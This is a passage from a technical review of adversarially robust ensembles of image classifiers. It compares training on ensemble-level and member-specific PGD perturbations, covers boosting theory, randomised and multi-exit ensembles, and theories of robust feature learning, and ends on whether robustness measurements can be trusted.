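*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) analyses the extreme case in which members fail independently on a given perturbed image. The chance that a majority vote fails then falls exponentially as the ensemble grows. If each member has a 30% chance of failing, a vote of three fails 21.6% of the time and a vote of 11 fails 7.8% of the time. But a typical perturbation would fool only about three of those 11 members, which makes it poor training material for the rest. An attack on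 the vote searches for images on which many members fail together, so the failures would no longer be independent.

Perturbations computed against several models also transfer better than you would expect from how well they transfer between pairs of models. In *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed a theory of attacks on unknown models and tested it on 54 models. They recommend computing the perturbation against more, and more varied, models. A member with almost no weight in the shared gradient is much like an unknown model, so a perturbation that fools the other members has a better chance of fooling it too.

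### Finding a perturbation that fools them all

A shared attack may miss some members because no single perturbation fools them all, or because the attack fails to find one that does. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, tested this on four classifiers of handwritten digits. They compared an attack that gives every member's loss the same weight with one that keeps moving weight to the members that are hardest to fool:

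| | Member A | Member B | Member C | Member D | All four fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under equal weights | 1.1% | 0.1% | 41.1% | 35.0% | 48.2% |
| Accuracy under adjusted weights | 2.5% | 0.4% | 7.4% | 5.8% | 90.2% |

A perturbation that fooled all four members existed for at least 90% of the images, but the attack with equal weights found one for only about half. The adjusted attack was only slightly less effective against A and B, and far more effective against C and D. The weight of D rose to 0.45 at first, then fell to about 0.3 once the attack had become more effective against D.

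Soft voting also shifts weight towards members that are still right, but with cross-entropy a confident member's gradient can vanish and undo this. Wang, Zhang and colleagues avoid this by using a loss based on the margin between logits, which does not flatten in the same way.

The gain depends on the setting. Adjusting the weights increased the share of images that fooled every member by a relative average of 17% on CIFAR-10 and 41% on the digits. The classifiers also had different designs, and none had been adversarially trained. Adversarial training would make it harder to find a perturbation that fools them all.

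Wang, Zhang and colleagues use adjusted weights in training only to defend single networks against several kinds of perturbation. If an ensemble were trained with the same attack, each image would get one perturbation shared by all members, with the most weight on whichever member resists it best. For an output-code ensemble, this attack would also be a stronger alternative to separate perturbations than the decoder-based attack that Philippon and Gagné tested.

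## Does a robust ensemble need robust members?

Attacking each member separately during training makes sense only if the members' own robustness matters. When members vote, robust members are enough to make the ensemble robust, but they aren't necessary, because a vote can be robust even if an attacker can fool each member individually. The members' own robustness matters much more in systems where one member may have to answer alone.

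### What robust members guarantee

The earlier inequalities showed that, under soft voting, the ensemble's worst-case loss is at most the average of its members' worst-case losses. This bound can be loose because it first averages the members' losses instead of their probabilities, and then gives each member its own worst perturbation. In the earlier example, where a, b and c each fail on a different third of the perturbations, the first step raises the loss from 0.57 to 0.92 and the second raises it to 2.30. The second step accounts for about four fifths of the gap because no single perturbation is worst for all three members. Guo and colleagues' diversity measure is the same gap, calculated with squared loss.

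A class with more than half of the average probability always wins a soft vote, so the ensemble is right whenever its loss is below ln 2, or about 0.69. If the bound, the average of the members' worst-case losses, is below 0.69, no allowed perturbation of the image can change the answer. This doesn't require every member to be robust. If the lowest probabilities that an attacker can force for the correct class, "cat", are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the corresponding losses average 0.61. The ensemble is therefore safe, even though the attacker can fool the third member when there are only two classes.

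PGD can't provide such a guarantee because it may miss a member's worst perturbation. Training each member on its own PGD perturbations therefore lowers an estimate of the bound, and the true bound may be higher.

### Three weak members and a robust vote

A small example shows how much more robust an ensemble can be than its members. The input has three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and each of three linear classifiers uses only one of them. Member a is right when x₁ > 0, b when x₂ > 0, and c when x₃ > 0, so all three are right at the point (1, 1, 1). The attacker may change all three numbers, and the size of the change is its Euclidean length.

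| What the attacker wants to fool | Cheapest change | Length |
|---|---|---|
| One member | Lower one number by 1 | 1 |
| The majority vote | Lower two numbers by 1 each | √2, or 1.41 |
| The average of the three scores | Lower all three numbers by 1 each | √3, or 1.73 |

An attack must go just beyond these lengths to succeed. With a limit of 1.2, the attacker can fool any member but neither kind of vote, so each member has a robust accuracy of 0% and both ensembles have 100%. The gap widens with more members of this kind. With 11, the lengths are 1, 2.45 and 3.32.

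The smallest attack that changes the majority vote leaves one of the three numbers unchanged. If all three members trained on the result, one of them would in effect be training on an unaltered input, which is the situation Philippon and Gagné object to. An attack on the average score affects every member, but with a limit of 1.2 it lowers each number by only 0.69, which is too little to make any member misclassify the input.

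The example depends heavily on how the limit measures the size of a change. Most of the image experiments limit the change to each colour value separately, so an attacker who can lower one number can lower all three by the same amount. If that amount is slightly more than 1, all three members fail at once, and so do the votes. Under such a limit, members protect one another only if they react differently to changes in the same values, and using different parts of the image isn't enough.

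Zhang and colleagues construct such a case. The input is a single number, 0, which the attacker can move by up to 1 in either direction. Each classifier is wrong on one stretch of length 0.1 and right everywhere else, so the attacker can fool any one of them. But the stretches of 20 such classifiers can be laid end to end to cover the whole range. Any point lies in one stretch, or in two where they meet, so at least 18 of the 20 classifiers are right.

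### What boosting requires of its members

Boosting builds an ensemble one member at a time, training each new member with more weight on the examples that earlier members got wrong. In ordinary two-class classification, each new member only has to do slightly better than random guessing on whatever weighting of the examples it receives. Two theories extend this to perturbed images, but they differ on whether the members must be robust.

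Abernethy, Awasthi and Kale (2021), in *A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness*, judge each member on its own worst perturbation. For a given image and wrong label, a member succeeds if it classifies the image correctly under every allowed perturbation, and fails if some allowed perturbation makes it choose that wrong label. They assume that, for any weighting of images and wrong labels, training can produce a member whose weighted successes exceed its weighted failures by a fixed margin. Under this assumption, they prove that some weighted vote of members classifies every training image correctly under every allowed perturbation.

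For each member, the proof assigns every training image a list of labels. The list contains every wrong label that a perturbation of the image can make the member output, and it contains the right label only if no perturbation fools the member. Ordinary boosting theory applies to these lists.

To check the condition, a developer has to search for a successful perturbation towards each wrong label, or nine searches per image on CIFAR-10. Abernethy and colleagues therefore also give a stricter version that needs only one search per image. It requires the new member's weighted robust accuracy to exceed 50% by a fixed margin, whatever the weighting.

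Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, only ask that for each weighting of the perturbed images, some available classifier does slightly better than chance. When all the weight falls on one image, Abernethy and colleagues need a classifier that no perturbation of that image can fool, and there is none in the example with the 20 stretches. But however the attacker spreads the weight over the range, at least one stretch receives no more than a tenth of the weight. The classifier that is wrong only on that stretch is right at least 90% of the time, which easily meets the condition of Zhang and colleagues.

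Requiring robust members is thus strictly stronger than the condition proposed by Zhang and colleagues. They prove that any set of classifiers that meets this requirement also meets their condition, and the example shows that the reverse is false. They also prove that no boosting method can guarantee a perfectly robust vote under a milder condition than theirs, because theirs holds whenever such a vote exists.

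The argument treats training as a game. The attacker chooses a mixture of perturbed images, and the defender chooses a mixture of classifiers, which amounts to choosing the weights of a vote. A minimax theorem shows that it doesn't matter who chooses first. So if there is a good classifier for every mixture of perturbed images, there is also a single weighted vote that classifies every perturbed image correctly.

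### MRBoost

MRBoost, the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues derive from this game, starts with equal weights on all perturbed images, each paired with a wrong label. A pair's weight grows by a fixed factor when the newest member chooses that wrong label and shrinks by the same factor when the member is right. The next member trains on the reweighted mixture. At the end, all members have an equal vote.

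The paper also proves that this vote approaches the best possible one as the number of rounds grows. The experiments use five rounds, but for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 colour values, the guarantee becomes informative only after more than a hundred million.

The version for neural networks uses PGD to find one strong perturbation per image, because it can't keep a weight for every possible perturbation. PGD attacks the summed logits of the members. The new member then trains on the perturbed images using its own loss, while the earlier members stay fixed. This loss is the usual cross-entropy plus a term that pushes down the logits of the wrong labels.

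Zhang and colleagues at first based the perturbations only on the earlier members. They noticed that training was more stable and converged faster when the new member also had to resist its own adversarial examples, so they included it in the sum that PGD attacks. They don't give figures for this change, but their observation is a practical argument for attacking a member while it trains, even if the theory doesn't require that member to be robust.

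They compared MRBoost with the boosting method of Abernethy and colleagues and with two large models trained in one go, on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255 and 20 steps of PGD:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MRBoost, five ResNet-18s | 86.16% | 54.42% |
| Abernethy and colleagues, five ResNet-18s | 82.78% | 53.28% |
| Five ResNet-18s trained jointly | 82.61% | 51.73% |
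| One ResNet-152, with slightly more parameters | 82.67% | 52.32% |

The experiment that found a 1.14-point lead over the rival method doesn't test whether a robust ensemble needs robust members, because in practice neither method requires a member to be robust by itself. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the rival algorithm also attacks the combined output of the members trained so far, and then trains the new member on a joint loss.

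MRBoost already had most of its lead after the first round, when each "ensemble" was a single network. It scored 51.92%, and the method it was compared with scored 50.97%. The extra loss term probably explains this early lead, since it gave a similar gain in ordinary adversarial training of a single network.

The appendix contains a more useful comparison. Zhang and colleagues ran both methods with the joint loss and with the member loss, apparently without changing what the attack targets:

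| Method | Joint loss: clean | Joint loss: robust | Member loss: clean | Member loss: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abernethy and colleagues | 82.78% | 53.28% | 85.81% | 52.52% |
| MRBoost | 84.62% | 54.00% | 86.16% | 54.42% |

The member loss gave better clean accuracy with both methods. For robust accuracy, it was slightly worse with one and slightly better with the other. The pattern was the same when the members started from random parameters instead of copies of their predecessors. So the choice of loss doesn't seem to matter much for robustness, at least when members train one after another.

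It is also doubtful that boosting beats a good single network. Zhang and colleagues trained a single Wide ResNet with the same extra loss term, and it kept 55.40% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, about a point more than the five boosted ResNet-18s. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, by Hassan Dbouk and Naresh Shanbhag, shows that larger adversarially trained networks can match MRBoost in both robustness and computation.

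### When chance decides who answers

A vote of five networks takes five times as much computation per prediction as one network. A randomised ensemble avoids the extra computation by picking one member at random for each input, so a weak member will sometimes be picked. Synergy-of-Experts also relies on one member's prediction, but it picks the most confident one, so a weak member does harm only when it is picked.

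An ensemble that answers with one randomly chosen member doesn't average predictions, so it doesn't benefit from the first step of the bound. Its only protection beyond the members' own robustness is that the attacker must choose one perturbation without knowing which member will answer. In the example with three linear classifiers and a limit of 1.2, voting never fails, but choosing a member at random fails one time in three. If the attacker knows which member will answer, the random choice always fails.

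For two members, Dbouk and Shanbhag work out exactly when a random choice helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of images on which an attacker can fool each member, and let π be the share on which the attacker can fool either member but can't fool both with the same perturbation. If each member answers half of the time, the attacker's success rate is:

$$\tfrac12\,(\eta_1+\eta_2-\pi)$$

This rate is lower than the better member's alone only if π is larger than the difference between η₁ and η₂. Suppose an attacker can fool each member on 50% of images, and π is 10%. Random choice then lowers the success rate to 45%. If the second member is weaker and the attacker can fool it on 62% of images, the rate is 51%, and the developer would do better to use only the first member. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that with two members, the best strategy is always either to choose each member half the time or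 to use only one.

They also show that if an attacker can fool each member of a pair on every image, a random choice between the two fails at least half of the time, however different their weaknesses are. Members of a randomised ensemble therefore need to be robust themselves, and about equally so. The limit on random choice does not apply to a vote, as the three linear classifiers show.

Pinot and colleagues had proposed a randomised pair that breaks this rule in *Randomization Matters* (2020). The first network goes through ordinary adversarial training. The second trains only on perturbations made for the first, and never on its own. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, an earlier paper by Dbouk and Shanbhag, tested such pairs on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255. With ResNet-20s, the second network had a robust accuracy of 0%. Yet PGD on the average of the two members' losses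 suggested that the pair was far more robust than a single network:

| ResNet-20 | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under ARC |
|---|---|---|
| First network alone | 45.7% | 42.4% |
| Randomised pair | 61.1% | 40.7% |

ARC, the paper's attack for randomised ensembles, goes through the members one at a time. For each one, it finds the direction in which the smallest change to the input would fool that member, and adds a step in that direction to the current perturbation. It keeps the new perturbation only if the ensemble's expected accuracy doesn't rise.

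The three linear classifiers also show why attacking the average loss can fail so badly. With the cross-entropy loss and a limit of 1.2, the perturbation with the highest average loss lowers each number by 0.69, and all three members still classify the input correctly. Lowering x₁ alone by 1.2 would give a lower average loss but would fool member a. So the attack fails even when PGD finds the exact maximum. In effect, it targets a blend of the members, while a randomised ensemble uses a single member for each prediction.

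Dbouk and Shanbhag compare the pair's 40.7% with the single network's 45.7%, a gap of 5 points. The gap is less than 2 points when both face ARC. Either way, the second network did not improve robustness, and the best policy was never to use it. Zhang and colleagues independently broke the same defence. They used a nine-layer network, and their attack averaged the members' probabilities instead of their logits. This attack lowered the pair's accuracy from 60.7% to 37.4%, compared with 45.1% for a single adversarially trained network of the same design.

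Giving members different weaknesses isn't enough either. Dbouk and Shanbhag built a randomised ensemble from three networks trained with DVERGE. Each network was about 87% accurate on perturbations made for another, but was fooled completely by perturbations made for it. If an attacker could fool only one network at a time, a randomly chosen network would be right about two thirds of the time. The ensemble's accuracy was 43.4% under PGD on the average loss and only 14.9% under ARC, so ARC was typically fooling two or all three networks at once.

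*Ensemble-in-One* (Cai, Ning and colleagues, 2023) uses random choice only during training. It replaces each layer of a network with two or more copies, so that every combination of copies forms a different path through the network. Duplicating 19 layers of a ResNet-20 gives 2¹⁹, or 524,288, paths. The paths train on one another's perturbations, as in DVERGE, and the developer then keeps only one randomly drawn path.

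This one path has to withstand attacks alone, although training never deliberately attacks it. The shared layers may help, because with two copies per layer, two random paths share about half their layers, so a perturbation made for one partly targets the other. Cai and colleagues report a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training gives, but only against black-box transfer attacks. Against white-box attacks, they claim an advantage over earlier methods of training diverse ensembles, most of which are very weak against such attacks.

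*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) describes an ensemble for tasks such as fraud detection in which a few members, chosen at random for each query, make the prediction together. Each member uses only some of an input's features, much like the three linear classifiers, and trains on data with random noise instead of adversarial perturbations.

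Their attacker sees only the predicted labels, and they measure robustness by the number of queries needed to find an input that gets through. Random answers make the boundary between the classes harder to locate, so this number should rise even if no member is robust. A higher number is useful against an attacker who has to stay unnoticed, but it is weak evidence of robustness against one who knows the members and can calculate a perturbation in advance. The experiments use only synthetic data, so it is hard to judge how well the method would work on real transactions.

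### Networks with several exits

In some networks, an attacker may know which member will make the prediction. A multi-exit network has classifiers, called exits, at several depths, so a device with little time can use the prediction from an early exit instead of running the network further. Each exit acts as a member of an ensemble, although it shares all of its earlier layers with the exits after it.

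*NEO-KD* (2023) presents a training method for such networks and compares two ways of attacking all the exits. The "max-average" attack first makes a separate perturbation for each exit. It then keeps the one that causes the highest average loss across all exits. The "average" attack looks directly for a single perturbation that maximises this average loss. The paper reports robust accuracy under 50 steps of PGD, averaged over the exits. The baseline is adversarial training on max-average perturbations, and NEO-KD adds two further loss terms to it:

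| Dataset | Exits | Baseline, max-average | Baseline, average | NEO-KD, max-average | NEO-KD, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 45.9% | 40.0% | 48.3% | 44.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 5 | 31.8% | 27.6% | 33.3% | 30.6% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 30.5% | 25.6% | 32.4% | 30.0% |

The attack on the average loss was stronger in every case, by 2 to 6 points, whereas the same kind of attack was far too weak against the randomised pairs. A likely reason is that exits share layers, so a perturbation that harms one rarely helps another, while the second network of each pair had learned to resist the perturbations that harmed the first. The training may also have contributed, since all these networks had trained only on max-average perturbations.

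Neither attack shows what happens when the attacker knows which exit will produce the prediction. An experiment on CIFAR-100 with seven exits covers this case by attacking one exit at a time, starting from images that all exits classify correctly. With baseline training, these attacks fooled the targeted exit on 73 to 82% of the images, but the other exits on only 24% on average. The attacks mainly affected the targeted exit and those near it. An attack on exit 6 fooled exit 7 on 42% of the images, while an attack on exit 1 fooled it on 13%.

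So an exit can look fairly safe when the attack targets another exit, yet fail most of the time when attacked directly. If users can stop at any exit, a developer should test the network by attacking each exit separately. The same reasoning favours training each exit on its own perturbations, though the experiments don't compare this with training on shared ones.

NEO-KD has two loss terms for the exits' predictions on altered images. The first trains each exit to match the average prediction that it and its neighbours give on the unaltered image. The second gives each exit its own set of wrong classes, much as ADP does for separate networks, so that the exits make different mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the first term alone raised accuracy under the average attack from 40.0% to 41.0%. The second alone lowered it to 39.0%, but using both raised it to 44.2%.

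NEO-KD seems to work mainly by making each exit more robust to attacks aimed directly at it, although the paper attributes the improvement largely to weaker transfer between exits. In the paper's CIFAR-100 results, the average success rate of attacks fell from 77% to 61% against the targeted exit, and from 23.7% to 20.1% against the other exits. The two networks were tested on somewhat different images, since each had to classify them correctly to begin with, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of 16 points.

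## Which approach teaches robust features?

Philippon and Gagné object to ensemble-level perturbations partly because a member that trains on perturbations chosen to fool other members may keep its non-robust features. The whole ensemble's robust accuracy was 7 to 8 points higher after training on member-specific perturbations than after training on ensemble-level ones. They conclude from this gap that ensemble-level perturbations don't let members learn equally robust features. But they don't examine any features or report how well each trained member withstands an attack.

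The gap in favor of member-specific perturbations could also be due to diversity among the members. As in the example of the three linear classifiers, a vote can be robust even when its members are not, as long as no single perturbation fools too many of them at once. Philippon and Gagné credit this kind of diversity for their ensemble's robustness without adversarial training.

### How to test what a member has learned

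The test that takes the least compute is to attack each member alone. A researcher would run a long PGD attack on one member's output, count the correct answers, and repeat this for all 16 members of both ensembles. This shows whether a member is robust, but not which features make it so. The test can also give a high score to a member that hardly uses the image. For the question "Ship?", a member that always outputs "no" is right on 90% of CIFAR-10 images, and no perturbation can change its output. The comparison should therefore match members with the same question and score the "yes" and "no" images separately.

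A second test directly applies the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues, who treat the activations in a network's last hidden layer as its features because the output is a weighted sum of them. Each of Philippon and Gagné's CIFAR-10 members has 256 such activations, according to the layer sizes they list. The researcher would measure how well each activation agrees with the correct bit, first on unaltered images and then on images that PGD has altered to push the activation as far as possible the wrong way.

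PGD may miss the worst perturbation, so a feature can look more robust in these results than it is. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that, under the definition, a robust feature plus a fragile term unrelated to the label can count as a useful non-robust feature. A member can also be more robust than its separate activations, because the worst perturbation for one activation may not be the worst for the others.

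Ilyas and colleagues' main experiment avoids measuring features one by one. It rebuilds the training images so that they contain mostly the features a given network uses:

1. Take a training image of, say, a cat, and record the network's last hidden layer.
2. Start from another training image, chosen at random without regard to its class.
3. Change its pixels by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, until it produces nearly the same hidden layer as the cat.
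4. Label the result "cat", and do the same for every training image.

They then train a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way, without any attacks, and test it on the original test images. The starting image's other features are useless for learning because they don't depend on the label. The attacks in this table limit the overall length of the perturbation:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, limit 0.25 | Robust accuracy, limit 0.5 |
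|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Images rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Images rebuilt from the adversarially trained network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |

The last network became fairly robust without being trained on any attacks, so its robustness must have come from the features in the images. Networks of a different design showed the same pattern, so the images probably don't merely encode the original network's weights.

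A researcher could compare the two kinds of perturbation by rebuilding the images from a member of each ensemble, training new networks on that member's question, and testing which are more robust. A clear difference would be strong evidence about features, but a null result would be weak evidence because this process loses so much robustness. At the larger limit, the new network kept less than a third of the original's robustness.

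Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, turn the procedure into a quicker test. They rebuild one set of images from an ordinary network and another from an adversarially trained one, then check how many images in each set a third network labels correctly as it trains. On CIFAR-10 and two other datasets, ordinary training mainly taught the features in the first set, and adversarial training shifted learning towards those in the second. Researchers could use the same two sets to test every member of both ensembles without further training. However, the sets don't cleanly separate robust from non-robust features, since an ordinary network presumably uses some robust ones.

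Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues tests whether the patterns that fool a network are real features or just quirks of that network. They alter each training image slightly until an ordinary network assigns it to the next class in the list, then label it as that class. To a person, every image looks mislabelled. A new network trained on these images still labels 43.7% of the original test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have learned from the perturbations, because every robust feature in the training set is paired with the wrong class.

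*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that even researchers who doubted the result later replicated and extended it. Running the same experiment on one member of the ensemble would show whether successful attacks on that member exploit useful non-robust features.

Pictures of a network's gradients or features are easier to produce but harder to interpret. Ilyas and colleagues prove, for a simple problem with two Gaussian classes, that adversarial training improves the worst-case alignment between the gradient and the line joining the class centres. *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) shows pictures of features from deep layers of a ResNet, including one that mixed a car with other patterns before adversarial training and looked like a car alone afterwards. Such pictures can suggest what changed, but they don't measure how much an ensemble member's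 answer depends on the feature.

### Training on perturbations made for other networks

The closest experiments on "unspecific" perturbations come from work on single networks. In adversarial training with one-step attacks, a network can lower its loss by making its own gradient misleading instead of becoming robust. To prevent this, Tramèr and colleagues took some of the perturbations from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the network being trained can't influence.

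They trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and replaced half of each batch with perturbed images. The source of the perturbations varied at random between batches. The figures below are accuracies, converted from the paper's error rates, with perturbations limited to 16/256. The transfer column gives the lowest accuracy over 20 attacks made with networks not used in training.

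| Source of training perturbations | Clean | One-step white-box attack | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 30.4% | 48.8% |
| The network itself | 78.0% | 73.4% | 59.2% |
| Itself and two fixed networks | 76.4% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| Itself and three fixed networks | 75.8% | 56.7% | 66.6% |

Perturbations made for other networks clearly helped against transfer attacks. They seem to reduce white-box accuracy, and the loss grows as the network's own share of the perturbations falls from all to a third and then a quarter. The white-box results are misleading as support for Philippon and Gagné, however, because the one-step attack was not equally effective against each network. Against the network trained only on its own perturbations, it achieved just 7% of the loss that a longer attack could reach. The figure rose to 13% with two fixed networks and 18% with three, almost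 the same as for an undefended network. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore only mean that the attack had started to work properly.

Results from stronger white-box attacks support the same conclusion. Adding a random first step to the attack cut the accuracy of the network trained on its own perturbations from 73.4% to 35.2%, and Tramèr and colleagues report similar results for the networks trained with outside perturbations. Training with outside perturbations therefore did not visibly reduce white-box robustness, which was low in both cases. A comparison with PGD training would have been more informative.

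The perturbations were also fairly specific to the network they targeted. An undefended Inception v3 misclassified 22% of clean images, 70% of images altered to fool it, and 44% of images altered to fool a related network, Inception v4. A shared perturbation may fool some members of an output-code ensemble much less often, because the members are trained on different questions. However, a shared attack adapts to every member's current weights, whereas Tramèr and colleagues' outside networks never changed.

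They also give a theoretical bound for attacks that the network wasn't trained on, which holds if those attacks are not much stronger than the training ones. The bound can't settle which approach teaches robust features, because it assumes that the new perturbations don't depend on the network under test, and an attack aimed at a particular ensemble member breaks that assumption.

In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) go further and use only perturbations made against other models. They trained four networks, each on PGD attacks against a different public model. Each network did well against attacks from its own source model but worse against attacks from the others. When attacker and defender each chose among their four options with optimal probabilities, the defender's accuracy was 73.0%. A single network trained on all four sources had between 90.4% and 96.3% accuracy, depending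 on the source of the attack. So what a network learns from another model's perturbations can be quite specific to that model, and training on several source models helps.

The finished CIFAR-10 network had 96.1% clean accuracy, compared with 96.3% for an undefended network, and kept 88.6% under the worst transfer attack. The best comparable network with ordinary adversarial training had 85.3% and 68.8%. If adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because a network stops using useful non-robust features, then a loss of 0.2 points suggests that this network still uses most of them. This indirect evidence favours Philippon and Gagné's view that training on perturbations made for other networks can protect against those perturbations while leaving many non-robust features in place.

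### What the theory of feature learning predicts

Li and Li (not the Li and colleagues who train ensembles) prove that adversarial training suppresses non-robust features in a simplified setting. Each image consists of patches, and each class has one robust and one non-robust feature. The robust feature is strong but appears in few patches, like a cat's ears, while the non-robust feature is weak but appears in many, like a faint texture. The attacker can erase the non-robust feature but can only weaken the robust one.

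The learner is a small network with two layers. Let B be one filter's sensitivity to the non-robust feature, and β the feature's strength in patch p. Early in training, B grows roughly as follows, leaving out constants and averaging:

$$B \;\leftarrow\; B+\eta\,B^{q-1}\sum_{p}\beta_p^{\,q}\Big(1-\min\Big\{\frac{\varepsilon}{\beta_p},\;\tilde\eta\sum_{s}B_s^{\,q}\Big\}\Big)^{q}$$

Here η is the size of the training step, $\tilde\eta$ is the size of the attack step, and s runs over the filters for the class. The minimum is the fraction of the feature that the attack removes from the patch. At first B is tiny, so the attack removes almost nothing and the network learns much as it would without attacks.

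In the simulation, q is 3, and an image has 15 weak patches of strength 1 and one strong patch of strength 2. The weak patches contribute 15 × 1³ = 15 to the initial growth and the strong one only 2³ = 8, so the non-robust feature grows faster at first. As B grows, the attack removes more of that feature, until none of it is left to learn from. But with the limit at 1.2, the attack can remove at most 60% of the robust feature, so that feature keeps growing and eventually dominates.

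The proof covers only attacks aimed at the learner itself, because it relies on the learner's own B to stop B's growth. As a rough extension, suppose the attack targets the average of 16 members, so that the sum over filters becomes an average over the members. If all members rely on the non-robust feature equally, nothing changes, and the shared attack suppresses it in every member. If only one member relies on it, that member's sum has to grow 16 times as large before its learning stops. Since the sum depends on the cube of B, B ends up about 2.5 times as high. The shared attack would still limit the feature, but later and less strictly.

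In Li and Li's setting, members with the same task have only one non-robust feature per class to learn, so the second case wouldn't arise. Real images presumably contain many such features, and different members could learn different ones. Philippon and Gagné's claim depends on something like this, or on members having different tasks.

Allen-Zhu and Li's theory comes closer to covering perturbations aimed at another function. It models each input as a combination of a few patterns from a large set. After ordinary training, each useful neuron responds to one pattern plus a faint mixture of all the others. The mixture has little effect on natural inputs, because they contain few patterns, but an attacker can exploit it by adding a small amount of every pattern. Adversarial training removes the mixture with only small changes to the weights.

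One part of their theorem holds for almost any way of choosing the training perturbations, which seems to include attacks on a different, fixed network, but it guarantees robustness only to perturbations chosen in the same way. The guarantee against all perturbations applies to training with a one-step gradient attack on the learner. Allen-Zhu and Li say in a footnote that they can't characterise the features learned under an arbitrary attack, since a poor attack may not force the network to remove the whole mixture. The theorem is therefore compatible with the failure that Philippon and Gagné describe, but doesn't show that it happens.

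The theory also suggests that the claim could be right for output-code ensembles but mostly wrong for soft-voting ones. The direction of the harmful mixture depends on the labels, not on a network's random starting parameters. Members of a soft-voting ensemble all learn the same labels, so they should share that direction, and a perturbation along it should test them all. Members of an output-code ensemble learn different yes-or-no labels, which would give them different directions.

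More recent work doesn't fill this gap. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) suggests that adversarially trained networks drop non-robust features partly because attacks increase the loss by flipping them. If so, training puts little pressure on an ensemble member to drop a feature that the perturbation doesn't flip. But the paper offers its explanation as a hypothesis, and for networks trained on attacks against themselves. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) does study the influence of a second network, explaining how a highly robust teacher can harm a student's feature learning, but the student in that setting is trained on the teacher's predictions.

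*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) argues that networks first learn features shared by several classes and later rely on them less as they memorise the training images, which lowers robust accuracy on new images. Philippon and Gagné trained their output-code ensembles for about 1,000 epochs. If one kind of perturbation brings on this forgetting sooner, members tested only at the end of training could look as if they had never learned robust features, so a good test would also measure them earlier in training.

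### Different weaknesses instead of robust features

An ensemble may be robust even if none of its members has robust features, because the members rely on different non-robust ones. Suppose three members each give a score of 1 in favour of the right answer, and an allowed perturbation can lower any one score to −1 but leaves the other two unchanged. None of the three scores is a robust feature, because each can fall to −1, but their average is a robust feature, because it never falls below 1/3.

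Philippon and Gagné's results without adversarial training fit this explanation. Their 16-bit ensemble kept 26.4% accuracy under attack, while the accuracy of soft-voting ensembles of 6 and 16 similar networks fell to almost zero. None of these ensembles' members had trained on perturbations, so robust features are an unlikely reason for the difference. But DVERGE's results under white-box attack showed that different weaknesses don't always help much.

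Ilyas and colleagues also argue that separately trained networks tend to learn similar non-robust features, which is a reason to doubt that ensemble members with the same task will differ much. They trained five network designs on perturbed images that carried the wrong labels. The original perturbations most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images.

It is unclear which training method makes the members' weaknesses differ more. Attacking each member separately gives each one different training images, which could make their weaknesses differ. An attack on the combined output searches for images on which enough members fail together to make that output wrong, so training on those images should reduce these shared failures.

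Measuring each member's accuracy under its own attack, and how many members a successful attack on the ensemble fools, would largely separate the two explanations, though both could be true. If members trained on their own perturbations were individually more robust, that would support Philippon and Gagné's explanation, and the rebuilt-image test could then check whether features are the reason. If they were no more robust individually but failed together less often, the gain would come from members having different weaknesses.

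None of these papers compares the features that members learn from the two kinds of perturbation. The closest evidence comes from Bui and colleagues, who found that both members were right under attack more often in the separately trained pair than in the jointly trained pair. This suggests that the separately trained members were more robust, but the training loss also differed between the pairs.

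The missing measurement would take little computation. Attacking 16 members separately for 200 steps on 2,000 images takes 6.4 million passes through one small network, less than 0.3% of the roughly 2.4 billion needed to train one of the ensembles with two-step attacks for 1,000 epochs. Philippon and Gagné have published their code, so anyone willing to retrain the two ensembles could run the test.

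## How far the robustness measurements can be trusted

An attack can fail because no allowed perturbation fools the ensemble or because the attack misses one that does. Both cases count toward robust accuracy, so every robust accuracy quoted so far is, apart from sampling error, an upper limit on the true value. A weak attack makes an ensemble look too robust, and if the attack is weaker against one ensemble than another, the measurements can rank the two in the wrong order.

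### Why attacks on ensembles miss perturbations

One cause is a hidden gradient. For a classifier with logits z, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is:

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the classifier is almost certain of the right label, $1-p_y$ and all the other probabilities are close to zero, so the gradient is tiny. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so this does no harm unless the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero, in which case PGD doesn't move. Croce and Hein (2020) showed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD achieved little. They divided the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, which changes none of the predictions, and this rescaling alone made the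 same attack work much better.

Ensembles have more places where this can happen, such as the softmax in each member of a soft vote and the tanh in an output-code decoder.

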